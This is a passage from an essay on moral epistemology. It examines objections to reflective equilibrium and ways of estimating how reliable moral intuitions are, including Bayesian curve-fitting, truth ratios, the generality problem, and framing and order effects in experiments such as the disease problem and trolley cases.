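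Rawls's proposal to discard judgments in which we have little confidence makes the method's conservatism worse. Knight objects with the example of someone on the far right who finds equality and liberty slightly appealing but has only a vague idea of what they involve. The rule would discard these hesitant judgments before any principle could support them, while keeping the confident ones. It seems better to include hesitant judgments but give them low weights, because several weak judgments that fit together might eventually outweigh a strong one.

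### Kelly and McGrath's random killer

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath put the problem of bad starting points more sharply in 2010. Imagine someone who judges that killing people at random is morally required. He is calm, well informed and confident, and has nothing to gain from it. On the usual account, this counts as a considered judgment, because the conditions concern how he judges and not what he judges. Suppose that he also revises his other beliefs until they fit. Their argument, in outline, is then:

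1. If reaching reflective equilibrium were enough to justify a moral belief, anyone who followed the method perfectly would be justified in the beliefs he ended up with.
2. Someone who started with the judgment that random killing is required could follow the method perfectly and still believe it at the end.
3. He would not be justified in believing it.
4. So reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough.

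A defender can deny the second premise for any realistic person. Someone who thinks that random killing is required will normally also have beliefs that conflict with this judgment, such as that pain is bad and that a stranger would wrong him by shooting him. When he applies the method, these beliefs give him reasons to revise the judgment. But Kelly and McGrath need only a possible person, and we can imagine one who gives the judgment a weight of 0.99 and has almost no beliefs that conflict with it.

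Yuri Cath suggests that the third premise may be false, because a perverse conclusion needn't be unreasonable for someone who starts with beliefs so different from ours. This is hard to accept if calling a conclusion "reasonable" is meant to recommend it in any way. Knight compares the killer with a scientist who is unshakeably committed to creationism. The scientist's findings are unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure, and nobody blames the procedure. But the comparison seems to help Kelly and McGrath. We call the creationist unreasonable because fossils and radioactive dating are evidence against his view, whether or not he responds to them. To say the same about the killer, we need moral evidence that counts against his view whatever he believes, and then equilibrium alone doesn't explain what makes a moral belief reasonable.

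We could add a rule that only justified judgments may enter the process. Most defenders of the method reject this, because deciding in advance which judgments are justified would require the moral and epistemological theories that the process is supposed to evaluate. That is a fair objection to using the rule as a filter, but it doesn't answer the argument, which requires only that some starting points be worse than others, even if we can't list the bad ones beforehand. Scanlon accepts this when he says a person may conscientiously seek equilibrium and still not be justified in the principles he reaches.

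### Unreliable intuitions and the charge of emptiness

The random killer is imaginary, but critics also argue that real people's considered judgments are poor evidence. Experiments suggest, for example, that philosophers judge cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. Singer adds that people condemn pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others because evolution gave them an emotional response to close-up violence. He concludes that moral theories should not be built to fit judgments like these.

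Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, replies that Singer's target is mainly spontaneous reactions, whereas the method uses considered judgments. If an emotional response of this kind distorts judgment, we can also add it to the conditions that disqualify a judgment from counting as considered, alongside self-interest and prejudice. Or we can keep the judgments and treat the finding as a background theory that lowers their weight, as happened when the credibility of the Footbridge verdict fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

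Singer anticipated this reply and said that it makes the method "close to vacuous". If every criticism of the method becomes one more consideration to weigh in applying it, it seems no empirical finding could discredit it. Joseph Raz similarly complained that the method amounts to the usual philosophical argument about which arguments are good. Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method still rules out declaring in advance that one class of judgments needs no testing, or that another doesn't count.

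Tersman also identifies two controversial commitments of the method. One is that no moral belief has any justification independent of its coherence with the others, which foundationalists deny. The other is that justified moral beliefs require general principles, which moral particularists deny. These commitments give the method content, but the first is hard to reconcile with answering Brandt by giving intuitions some credibility of their own. Defenders can drop the second by seeking agreement among judgments alone, as a definition in the index of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* suggests. But making the method more flexible to answer objections also leaves it with less content.

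Whether a finding could discredit the method depends on what people claim for it. If the method is only the advice to take everything relevant into account, no finding could show that the advice is bad. But people also recommend it as a procedure that real thinkers can use to improve their views, and that claim can be tested. Suppose psychologists found that people who spent months on the method became more confident but were just as likely as before to give different verdicts when someone reordered the cases. This would be good evidence that the procedure doesn't correct such errors in practice, even if it could for an ideal thinker.

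If we made the more sweeping discovery that no moral judgment of any kind has any tendency to be true, the method would have nothing to adjust and would justify no moral conclusions. Tersman notes that such scepticism would threaten rational argument in ethics whatever theory of justification we accept. It would also threaten Singer's utilitarianism, since he relies on the judgment that five deaths are worse than one.

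The charge of emptiness is partly about vagueness, because the instruction to "take compensatory measures" leaves their size unspecified. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a formal model in which an agent has a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. Such a model can show that the idea is consistent and can be spelled out, but not how much to trust a verdict about a trolley case.

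### Fitting a curve to noisy data

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) draws a lesson from unreliable intuitions by comparing moral theorising to fitting a curve to data, a comparison he credits to Robin Hanson. Suppose a scientist measures how far a spring stretches under ten different weights, and her measurements lie near a straight line. She could draw the line, which misses most of the points slightly, or a wiggly curve that passes through all ten. If her ruler is very accurate, the departures from the line are probably real, but if it is poor, they are probably errors, and the line is likely to predict the next measurement better.

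In the moral version, verdicts about cases are the measurements and moral theories are the curves. In *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics*, Jaime Sevilla describes giving each theory an initial probability, based on background information, simplicity and hunches, and then revising it in light of the verdicts, allowing for possible noise and bias in them.

Suppose a simple principle fits eight of ten verdicts, and a complicated one, full of exceptions, fits all ten. We start out 90% confident in the simple principle and 10% confident in the complicated one. If each verdict independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the two disputed verdicts favour the complicated principle by (0.95 / 0.05)² = 361 to 1, and its probability rises to about 98%. If each verdict has only a 60% chance of being correct, they favour it by (0.6 / 0.4)² = 2.25 to 1, and its probability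 rises only to 20%. In that case, we should keep the simple principle and conclude that the two verdicts are probably wrong.

A bias that affects several verdicts at once further weakens the case for the exceptions. Suppose the two disputed verdicts are each 95% reliable, but the same reaction to physical contact produces both, so they are always right or wrong together. They then count as one piece of evidence, which favours the complicated principle by 19 to 1, and the principle's probability is about 68% instead of 98%. Beckstead advises being especially suspicious of judgments that fit the pattern of a known bias, even when we feel sure that the bias didn't produce them.

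He gives three reasons to think moral judgments are very noisy: societies have accepted practices that now look absurd, psychologists have found many biases, and philosophers have shown that some of our firmest convictions contradict each other. He concludes that we should give less weight to fit with intuition and more to general considerations such as simplicity. He also thinks we should compare theories over whole classes of judgments rather than reject one because of a few counterexamples. On this view, a principle might survive the surgeon case if it did well enough elsewhere.

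According to Sevilla's summary, Beckstead responds to the objection that moral philosophers reason a priori and don't take measurements. His example is a student who wonders whether every differentiable function is continuous and tries out some examples. She is also reasoning a priori, but each example reasonably changes how confident she is. *Issues in meta normative ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different difficulty. Calling an intuition biased assumes there is something for it to be wrong about, whereas reflective equilibrium can look like drawing a map without a territory. A realist can accept that assumption. Someone who follows Rawls in treating the method as a kind of psychology has to say what counts as error, perhaps a departure from the judgments people would make if they were calm and fully informed.

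The inference from noisy intuitions to simple principles is weaker than the one from noisy measurements to straight lines. Simple laws in physics have a long record of successful predictions, and moral principles have no comparable record. If Ross is right that there are several basic duties with no formula for ranking them, the moral truth is quite complicated. Beckstead also says that judgments about general principles, like judgments about cases, are less reliable than most people believe. If we cut the credibility of both claims in the earlier example by 0.3, "Always save the greater number" falls to 0.5 and the Footbridge verdict to 0.6, so the verdict is still more credible. The unreliability of intuitions is a reason to favour the principle only if intuitions are less reliable about cases than about principles, or if we already have a reason to expect the moral truth to be simple.

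Even with such a reason, we would have to choose among simple principles. "Never kill anyone" is at least as simple as "Always save the greater number". The first principle forbids the push but also forbids throwing the switch, which most people in all three surveys approved of.

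## Measuring reliability without knowing the right answers

In the curve-fitting example, the choice between the two principles depended on how likely each verdict was to be correct. The example used made-up probabilities, but making such a choice in practice requires estimating the real ones.

### Truth ratio and four other properties

The *reliability* of a judgment process is the fraction of its judgments that are correct. For example, a hospital ethics committee that gets 80 out of 100 verdicts right has a reliability of 0.8.

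Whether a truth ratio is good depends on the alternatives. Killoren's *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement* (2010) describes two men who want only to do the right thing. Jeb considers the facts about an act and asks himself whether it seems right, while Matt tosses a coin. On yes-or-no questions, Matt will be right about half the time, so Jeb's intuition is worth consulting only if its truth ratio is above 0.5. Even a small advantage could matter. If you know a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, you shouldn't believe the next toss will be heads, but you should bet on heads if you have to bet at even odds. Killoren thinks that someone who has to act may likewise be justified in following an intuition that he isn't justified in believing.

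Judgments can also have a high truth ratio without being evidence. Suppose 90 of the committee's 100 cases involve permissible treatments, and the committee approves everything. Its truth ratio is 0.9, but its approval is no evidence that a treatment is permissible, because it would have approved an impermissible treatment too.

It is easy to confuse the truth ratio with four other properties.

| Property | A committee has it if | Do we need the right answers to check? |
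|---|---|---|
| High truth ratio | most of its verdicts are true | Yes |
| Stability | it gives the same verdict on the same case at different times | No |
| Consistency | its verdicts could all be true together | No |
| Calibration | about 80% of the verdicts it is 80% sure of are true, and so on for other levels | Yes |
| Reliability in the psychologist's sense | repeated measurements of it give similar results | No |

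A committee that always lets rich patients jump the queue is stable, even if its verdicts are unjust. It becomes inconsistent if it also holds that wealth should make no difference. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so a committee that is 60% sure of each verdict is perfectly calibrated if it is right 60% of the time, but not if it is right 95% of the time. Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable if people get similar scores when they retake it. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable in this sense, and so is a questionnaire that accurately records the same false moral opinions every year.

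### The circle

An answer key for moral questions would have to come from some judgment process. If it came from the process we are testing, that process would pass automatically. If it came from a different process, we would first need to know that process's truth ratio.

Killoren explains that people tend to find their own intuitions trustworthy because a mechanism wouldn't be the source of someone's intuitions unless its results seemed plausible to that person. A slaveholder who examined his own sense of justice would have found it trustworthy. Killoren infers that psychologists are unlikely to discredit moral intuition as a whole just by describing how it works. They could if they found that a malevolent demon who knew the moral truth was feeding us falsehoods, but they will probably find something more ordinary.

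Critics who want to discredit only some moral judgments face a similar difficulty. According to Sinhababu, Regina Rini argues that every such attempt so far depends on moral assumptions. A critic might distrust disgust because it leads people to condemn harmless acts. But he must already have decided that those acts are permissible, and someone who trusts disgust will disagree.

### What inconsistency alone shows

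When someone's moral judgments contradict each other, we know that at least one is mistaken, even if we don't know which. Suppose that 1,000 people judge two versions of a case that differ only in the victim's name, and 200 of them call the act wrong in one version and permissible in the other. The correct answer must be the same for both versions, so each of these 200 people made one true judgment and one false one. Of the 2,000 judgments, therefore, at least 200 are false and at least 200 are true.

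The other 800 people made 1,600 judgments. If all of these are true, the truth ratio is 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.9, and if all are false, it is 200 / 2,000 = 0.1. More generally, if a share *d* of the people reverse their verdict, the truth ratio lies between *d*/2 and 1 − *d*/2. If everyone reverses, it is exactly 0.5, the same as for Matt's coin. If nobody does, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so perfect consistency, which even Kelly and McGrath's random killer could have, rules out no truth ratio.

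The truth ratio is 0.1 or 0.9 only if the 800 people all agree. If 600 of them call the act wrong both times and 200 call it permissible both times, the truth ratio is 0.7 or 0.3, depending on which group is right. The limits can also reveal poor calibration. If the 1,000 people were on average 95% sure of their judgments, they were overconfident, because at most 90% of the judgments are true.

Inconsistency pushes the estimate of a process's truth ratio towards 0.5, not towards 0. Sinhababu's claim that inconsistency pushes a process towards unreliability is therefore true for anyone who expected a truth ratio of 0.95 and now learns that it can't exceed 0.9. But someone with no idea how reliable the process was might have thought every truth ratio equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. She should still expect 0.5 after learning about the 200 reversals, though she can now rule out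 the extremes.

The calculation makes two assumptions. One is that the two versions are morally equivalent, which is itself a moral claim. This claim is uncontroversial when the versions differ only in a name, but less so when one version of a trolley case has an extra stretch of track. An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking the same question twice in the same words. Sinhababu avoids it by considering flat contradictions, such as the beliefs that genocide is permissible and that it is impermissible.

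The other assumption is that one of the two answers is true. An error theorist would say that all 2,000 judgments are false, which removes the lower limit but not the upper one. The lower limit also disappears when there are more than two possible answers, because all the answers people give might be wrong. If one process led equal numbers of people into ten religions that contradict one another, at most one group would have the true religion, so the process's truth ratio on that question would be at most 0.1.

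### A route through non-moral evidence

Limits as wide as 0.1 and 0.9 don't help much in deciding what to believe about Footbridge. Sinhababu thinks we can often do better by looking at how a process performs outside ethics. He proposes three stages:

1. Classify the processes that produce beliefs by how they work, so that a process's accuracy in some cases predicts its accuracy in others.
2. Estimate the truth ratio of each process from its non-moral results and from any contradictions among its results.
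3. Adjust your confidence in a moral claim in light of the truth ratio of the process that led you to believe it.

None of the premises is a moral claim, so this procedure would avoid the circle. It would also cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" by induction. If most beliefs that a process produces are true, then a moral belief it produces is probably true too.

He uses the telescope as his model. Galileo could check what it showed of ships and lighthouses, but he had no independent way to check what it showed of Jupiter's moons. Someone could have objected that the earth and the heavens are so different that success with one is no evidence of success with the other. Astronomers would have lost a great deal by accepting this objection. In 1676, centuries before spacecraft could check what telescopes showed of Jupiter, Ole Rømer used a telescope to observe an eclipse of Jupiter's moon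 Io and put the speed of light at 214,000 km/s, within 30% of the correct figure.

A method's failures on some subjects also give us reason to distrust it on new ones. Sinhababu imagines a man, Ed, who knows that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love. Ed has paid to have his head frozen after he dies, hoping that a future society will revive him. When his friends call this wishful thinking, he agrees, but replies that wishful thinking has never misled him about freezing his head. This is a poor defence, because wishful thinking has failed him on other subjects.

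On this view, accuracy depends on general conditions, or *parameters*, and not on subject matter. People can't normally see bacteria because most bacteria are too small, but they can see one species that grows up to 0.75 mm long. If someone can recognise frogs at 20 metres in daylight but not by moonlight, we can predict without any special knowledge of frogs that he will do no better in total darkness. Similarly, a process should not become more or less accurate merely because its subject is moral.

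The third stage is simple when a belief has only one source. If you learn that the process behind it has a truth ratio of 0.1, and you have no other evidence, you should give up the belief. When there are two sources, you have to combine them. Sinhababu imagines drawing a marble from an urn that holds 99 red marbles and one green one, in light so dim that his colour vision is only 90% reliable. He should be more than 99% confident that the marble is red if it looks red, but less than 90% confident that it is green if it looks green.

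He doesn't calculate how much less, but Bayes' theorem gives exact figures if we assume that his vision is equally accurate for both colours. A marble that looks red is red with probability

(0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.999,

and a marble that looks green is green with probability

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083.

A process that is right 90% of the time can still produce a verdict that is probably wrong. If a 99% reliable process supports a moral claim that you initially gave even odds, and an independent 90% reliable process supports its denial, the denial has about an 8% chance of being true. You can match your confidence in a verdict to the truth ratio of the process behind it only if you have hardly any other evidence. Sinhababu thinks this is the usual situation in ethics, because evidence for moral claims is scarce. Someone who treats emotions, testimony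 and experience as separate sources of evidence will think it is rare.

### Large numbers and dying birds

Intuitive reasoning about large numbers does badly outside ethics. When psychologists ask people to mark one million on a line that runs from one thousand to one billion, they often put it halfway along, though it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. Sinhababu suggests that the same process, which psychologists call *compression*, distorts moral judgments about large harms. He cites an experiment in which three groups said how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. He gives the median offers as $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

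The original experiment was slightly different. In 1991, researchers asked roughly 1,200 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls how much their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to put wire nets over ponds of waste oil where migratory waterfowl were dying. The $80, $78 and $88 are means, calculated after the researchers removed protest answers and other unusable ones. The differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. The median was $25 in all three groups, so the typical offer did not change when the number of birds increased a hundredfold.

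The shoppers' mistake, if they made one, is harder to identify. The questionnaire also told them that the birds at risk were much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of a population of 8.5 million, so the loss may have seemed minor to every group. In an early focus group, many people had estimated what the scheme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The researchers changed the wording to prevent this, but anyone who still did it had little reason to name a higher price for more birds, since the ponds would need the same nets. An offer of money also differs from a moral judgment, because a shopper may think that 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000 but have only $25 to spare.

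Compression also doesn't fit the results very well. Someone who puts a million halfway between a thousand and a billion treats each thousandfold increase as an equal step, as on a logarithmic scale. If the shoppers' offers had been proportional to the logarithm of the number of birds, the mean of $80 for 2,000 birds would have risen to about $128 for 200,000. The researchers would probably have detected a rise that large. In a companion experiment, one group offered a mean of $144 to limit the damage from small oil spills, while another offered a mean of only $95 to limit the damage from all spills, small ones included. Misjudging the size of large numbers can't explain that difference. The shoppers' answers may well be confused, but if compression isn't the cause, we can learn little about them from people's errors with number lines. Sinhababu does say that his psychological hypotheses need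 more empirical support and are mainly meant to illustrate the method.

### Which process produced the judgment?

The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, and these may have different truth ratios. The problem of deciding which type counts is called the *generality problem*. It arises in the bird example and affects every use of the method. In an example of Sinhababu's, Rene sees that Elisabeth has sent him a letter. His belief comes from visual perception, which is usually right. But the process that produced it also belongs to the type "visual perception of letters or wishful thinking", which is often wrong.

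Sinhababu adopts a solution from James Beebe and Samuel Kampa, on which the right type is the broadest one whose members share a causal structure and whose truth ratio is statistically predictable. Samples of gold have the same atomic structure, so once we have seen a few melt at 1,064 °C, we can expect the others to do the same. Visual perception and wishful thinking work in different ways, so we can't group them together to discredit Rene's belief.

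This gets Rene's case right, but moral judgments are harder to classify. Suppose a sexual practice disgusts a woman and she concludes that it is wrong. Sinhababu asks whether the process here is disgust about sexual practices, disgust in general, or emotion as a whole, and leaves the answer to future research. The answer could greatly affect how confident she should be. Suppose a fifth of emotion-based beliefs come from disgust, and 30% of these are true, compared with 80% of those from other emotions. The truth ratio of emotion as a whole is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7. With no other evidence, she should be 30% confident in her judgment if the process is disgust in general and 70% confident if it is emotion as a whole.

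Trial and error would show whether to treat two uses of a telescope separately. If telescopes had worked for ships but not for mountains, people would have learned to distinguish those uses. Nobody can observe a moral judgment succeeding or failing in this way, so we have to rely almost entirely on causal structure to decide which judgments to group together, but psychologists can find both similarities and differences between any two judgments.

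Killoren uses open-heart surgery to show how much the differences could matter. Many people react to the sight of it with disgust or even horror, which is no evidence that the surgery is wrong. This doesn't settle whether the bad feeling people get from Footbridge is evidence, because the two reactions differ. Watching the surgery disgusts Killoren without giving him the intuition that the surgeon is doing anything wrong, whereas imagining the push gives him both a bad feeling and the intuition that the push is wrong. If emotion produces the intuition, the two emotions must differ psychologically, and this difference might make one of them evidence and the other not. Killoren hasn't shown that the feeling about Footbridge is reliable, but a critic would need to rule out this possibility before using the surgery to discredit it.

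### From non-moral to moral accuracy

Even if a single process produces both moral and non-moral beliefs, it may not be equally accurate about both. Sinhababu points out that philosophers of very different schools already infer how reliable a process is about morality from how reliable it is about other things. Huemer trusts moral intuition partly because intuition works in mathematics. J. L. Mackie, the error theorist, thought that we project our feelings onto things, so that if a fungus disgusts us, we may think foulness is a quality of the fungus itself. He can argue that we make the same mistake when we call an act wrong. Huemer and Mackie reach opposite conclusions because they start from different processes.

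The telescope also had an advantage that moral intuition may lack. Light from Jupiter's moons reaches the lens just as light from a ship does, so in both cases the image depends on what is there. But an instrument can work in exactly the same way when its output no longer depends on the facts in question. If someone points the telescope at a distant painting of a fleet, the image is just as sharp, but it is no evidence that there are any ships.

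A good record outside ethics therefore doesn't answer Harman's challenge, unless moral facts are natural facts that affect our minds in the usual ways. Sinhababu accepts that if moral properties are abstract, the accuracy of the senses may not carry over to judgments about them. In that case, he suggests looking at how accurate rational intuition is about other abstract subjects, such as mathematics. That is a closer comparison, though it isn't clear how intuition connects us with mathematical facts either.

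Sinhababu also mentions a case in which the inference would fail. One psychological hypothesis is that the process we use to detect other people also leads us to believe in gods. This process is very accurate about people, but if there are no gods, it is wrong every time it detects one. He responds that induction sometimes fails, but that people who bet against it for that reason will lose more often than they win. This is a fair reply to someone who only points out that the inference could fail. But in ethics we have a specific reason for doubt, since nobody has identified the connection that would make a moral judgment accurate.

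The method therefore seems better at showing that a process is unreliable than that it is reliable. We can see that Ed's wishful thinking is a bad way to form beliefs on any subject. But to show that a process is reliable in ethics, we would need to know that it responds to moral facts, and success on other subjects is at best indirect evidence of that.

### The argument for hedonism

Sinhababu ends his paper with a hypothesis about where his method might lead. *Phenomenal introspection* is the process of attending to your own experience to find out what it is like. When you listen to music, it tells you how loud your experience of the sound is. Some philosophers think that it also tells you that pleasure is good, and Shelly Kagan has written that this seems almost self-evident to anyone who is feeling pleasure. A later essay, by Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*,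 turns the hypothesis into an argument that can be put as follows:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it generates are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection is reliable when it generates the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in generating moral beliefs.
4. So we should accept *ethical hedonism*, the view that pleasure is the only good thing.

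The support for the second premise is that introspection is very accurate about matters such as loudness. To support the third, the original paper describes a hypothetical case in which scientists discover that all other fundamental moral beliefs come from emotional reactions, which differ between people and so lead them to contradict one another, even about genocide.

It is not obvious how to measure the accuracy of introspection. An audiologist can check whether a sound was loud, but a woman with damaged hearing who says a loud sound seemed faint to her is not mistaken about her experience. Philosophers widely agree that phenomenal introspection is highly reliable, and it would be strange to doubt someone's report of severe pain. But we trust these reports because they seem undeniable, not because they have a record of success like the telescope's. People give much the same reason for trusting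 moral intuitions.

Goodness also seems different in kind from loudness. Two people could agree completely about what a torturer's pleasure feels like and still disagree about whether it is good, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing about what a sound is like to hear and disagreeing about how loud it seems. A hedonist can say that the pleasure is good in itself and that only the victim's suffering is bad. That may be right, but it is a moral argument, and the torturer could not confirm it by paying closer attention to his feelings. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that non-naturalists, who think the value of pleasure is something over and above pleasure itself, can't appeal to a special, direct access to pleasure's goodness to answer the basic objection about how we could know such a value. A naturalist could say that goodness just is a feature of the experience, but introspection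 alone doesn't seem to establish that either.

Even if the third premise is true, it doesn't quite establish hedonism, because a hedonist has to hold that friendship and knowledge are not good in themselves. Sinhababu says that if inconsistency makes the emotional process unreliable, any moral belief it generates has a low probability. But if the process is no better than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions, and we have no other evidence, the claim that friendship is good in itself has a probability of 0.5. That is a reason to suspend judgment about the claim, not to deny it. The hedonist could retreat to the view that pleasure is the only thing we have good reason to believe is good.

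Hedonism would also leave open whether to push the man off the footbridge. The bystander might learn by introspection that his own pleasure is good, and he could reasonably infer that other people's is too. He would still need to know whether he may kill one person to preserve more pleasure for five others, and he couldn't learn that by examining what pleasure is like.

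## Judgments that change with irrelevant factors

Another way to look for mistakes without knowing the right answers is to change something about a question that shouldn't matter and see whether people's answers change. Petrinovich and O'Neill did this in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (1996), using dilemmas in which one group of people or another would die. Half the participants read about killing and the other half about saving, although the outcomes were identical. In Switch, people were more likely to agree with turning the trolley if they read that it would save the five than if they read that it would kill the one.

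The wording here seems to be an *irrelevant factor*, one that affects a judgment but makes no difference to whether the judgment is correct. When people change their judgment because someone describes or orders the same options differently, the change is a *framing effect*. Philosophers have built an argument on such effects:

1. Some factors, such as the wording of a question, make no difference to which act is right.
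2. People's judgments about some cases change with these factors.
3. If someone's judgment changes while the correct answer stays the same, she is wrong at least once.
4. So the processes behind these judgments are unreliable, to the extent that such changes are common.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong takes the stronger view that people who ought to know about framing effects can't justifiably believe a moral claim just because it seems true. They need to support it by inference from something else. Huemer's principle allows this conclusion if framing effects count as grounds for doubt.

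### Who decides that a factor is irrelevant?

The first premise is a moral claim, so a critic who uses it may seem to be assuming some of the correct moral answers in advance. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, reply that psychologists can show unreliability by using factors that both sides agree are irrelevant. This works well for wording and order, but people can be wrong about whether a factor is relevant.

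Suppose a woman agrees that wording shouldn't matter but judges the same case differently when it is reworded. She has made a mistake by her own standards, and a critic can show this without relying on any moral premise she rejects. But a slaveholder who treats an injury as a crime when the victim is white and as nothing when the victim is black thinks that skin colour matters, so he will see no inconsistency in his verdicts. To call them unreliable, the critic has to argue that he is wrong about skin colour.

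A utilitarian who recoils from pushing the man in Footbridge reacts differently depending on whether a death is a means or a side effect, even though he believes this makes no difference. Something in his views is mistaken, but it might be his theory rather than his reaction.

Researchers also disagree about whether particular factors are irrelevant. One study described a case in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the person with the gun was "Jim", 53% of non-philosophers thought he was morally obliged to shoot, but when it was "you", only 19% thought so. Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) doubts that it is one, because people know a lot about their own motives, abilities and likely distress, and nothing about Jim's. This difference in knowledge could explain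 some of the gap, but experimenters would need to describe Jim's character and abilities in more detail to find out how much.

### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known framing effect in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

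Both groups faced the same choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, but 72% of the first group favoured the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently under the other wording. In that case, if exactly one option is right, at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, by the earlier calculation about reversals.

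We can do better than this minimum by counting the wrong answers directly.

| If the right choice is | Wrong answers when people read "saved" | Wrong answers when people read "die" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| the certain outcome | 28% | 78% | 53% |
| the gamble | 72% | 22% | 47% |

So if exactly one option is right, about half of the answers are wrong, whichever option it is, and the answers are no more accurate than Matt's coin.

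The proviso is doubtful, though, because the gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as the certain programme, so someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no reason to prefer either. Tversky and Kahneman asked which programme people would "favor". If both programmes are permissible, a person may favour one on a whim, and the wording may influence her choice without her making any moral mistake. But if people meant that the programme they chose was morally better, and the two are equally good, every answer was wrong under both wordings. The share of mistaken answers could therefore be anything from none to all, depending on what people meant and what is true.

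Demaree-Cotton leaves the disease problem out of her survey of framing effects on moral judgment because it asks people what they would choose. She thinks this is different from asking them to evaluate a choice morally, and that people probably process the two questions differently.

Some critics also deny that the two descriptions give the same information. People might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The certain programme would then be better under the first description than under the second. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics have to make this objection case by case, and that framing effects still show unreliability wherever the descriptions are equivalent.

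### How large the effects are

McDonald and colleagues looked for every published experiment in which researchers described the same moral options positively to some people and negatively to others. They pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. In most of these experiments, each participant saw only one wording, and the pooled effect was d = 0.50.

The statistic *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. If people rate an act on a seven-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of two points, a *d* of 0.50 means that changing the wording moves the average rating by one point. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

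If ratings follow a bell curve and opinion is evenly divided overall, an effect of *d* = 0.50 means that about 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under the other.

The true effect is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. McDonald and colleagues found suspiciously few small studies with weak effects, and a cluster of results at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical studies to make the distribution of results symmetrical, which reduced the effect to 0.22. On the same assumptions, that is about 54% approval against 46%. The 0.22 estimate is rough because the correction relies on a guess about unseen results, but it still differs clearly from zero.

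The famous result is also much larger than the average. A fall from 72% to 22% corresponds to a *d* well above 1, whereas the average was 0.55 for the unmodified disease problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios. Effects were about as large for students as for other people, and not significantly smaller when no lives were at stake (0.43 against 0.51). But results varied widely between experiments, more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any particular case.

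The disease problem also supplied nearly half of the individual effects in the analysis. McDonald and colleagues say they excluded experiments in which people merely expressed a preference, but the question in the original problem appears to call for only a preference. The 0.46 figure for the other scenarios is therefore more informative about moral judgment, though many of those scenarios are variants of the disease problem.

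### Order and comparison

The order in which people read cases also affects their verdicts. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton describes, Nick wants to sell his car and lies to the buyer, Kathy, about a defect that makes a third of such cars break down. Participants rated how immoral the lie was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first.

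Trolley cases show a more curious pattern. The table gives the percentage of people who rejected the proposed act in three studies, by Lanteri and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (*Order effects in moral judgment*, 2012), as reported in Demaree-Cotton's survey. "Loop" is Thomson's case in which the side track leads back towards the five.

| Case and study | More acceptable case first | Less acceptable case first |
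|---|---|---|
| Switch (Lanteri and colleagues) | 6% | 22% |
| Footbridge (Lanteri and colleagues) | 54% | 52% |
| Loop (Liao and colleagues) | 34% | 56% |
| Switch (Wiegmann and colleagues) | 32% | 68% |
| Footbridge (Wiegmann and colleagues) | 76% | 80% |

People who have just considered Footbridge are more likely to object to turning the trolley in Switch, but people who have just considered Switch are hardly more willing to push in Footbridge. Wiegmann and colleagues report the largest effect, but they had only 25 participants in each order, so their exact percentages are not very reliable.

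These people may have learned something from the case they read first. Someone who starts with Footbridge notices how bad it is to kill one person to save five, which is a reason to think again about Switch. On this view, order matters only because it determines which considerations people have in mind. Even if so, that doesn't make both sets of verdicts correct. Either the comparison with Footbridge is a good reason to condemn turning the trolley, and those who read Switch first approved of something wrong, or it is a bad reason that misled those who read Footbridge first. A better test would let everyone read all the cases and then answer again, to show whether order affects people's settled verdicts or only their first ones.

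That hope is weaker for Loop. Most people reject turning the trolley after reading Footbridge, but only a minority do after reading Switch, so a theorist who cites "the intuition" about Loop needs to specify which one. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help either, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that framing and order effects on familiar dilemmas were no smaller among people with a high level of expertise in them.

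Moral judgments also depend on whether people judge cases one at a time or together. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, that compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly killing one person, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few. Participants considered the direct killing worse when they rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing worse when they rated the two side by side. The reversal appeared both between groups and within the same people.

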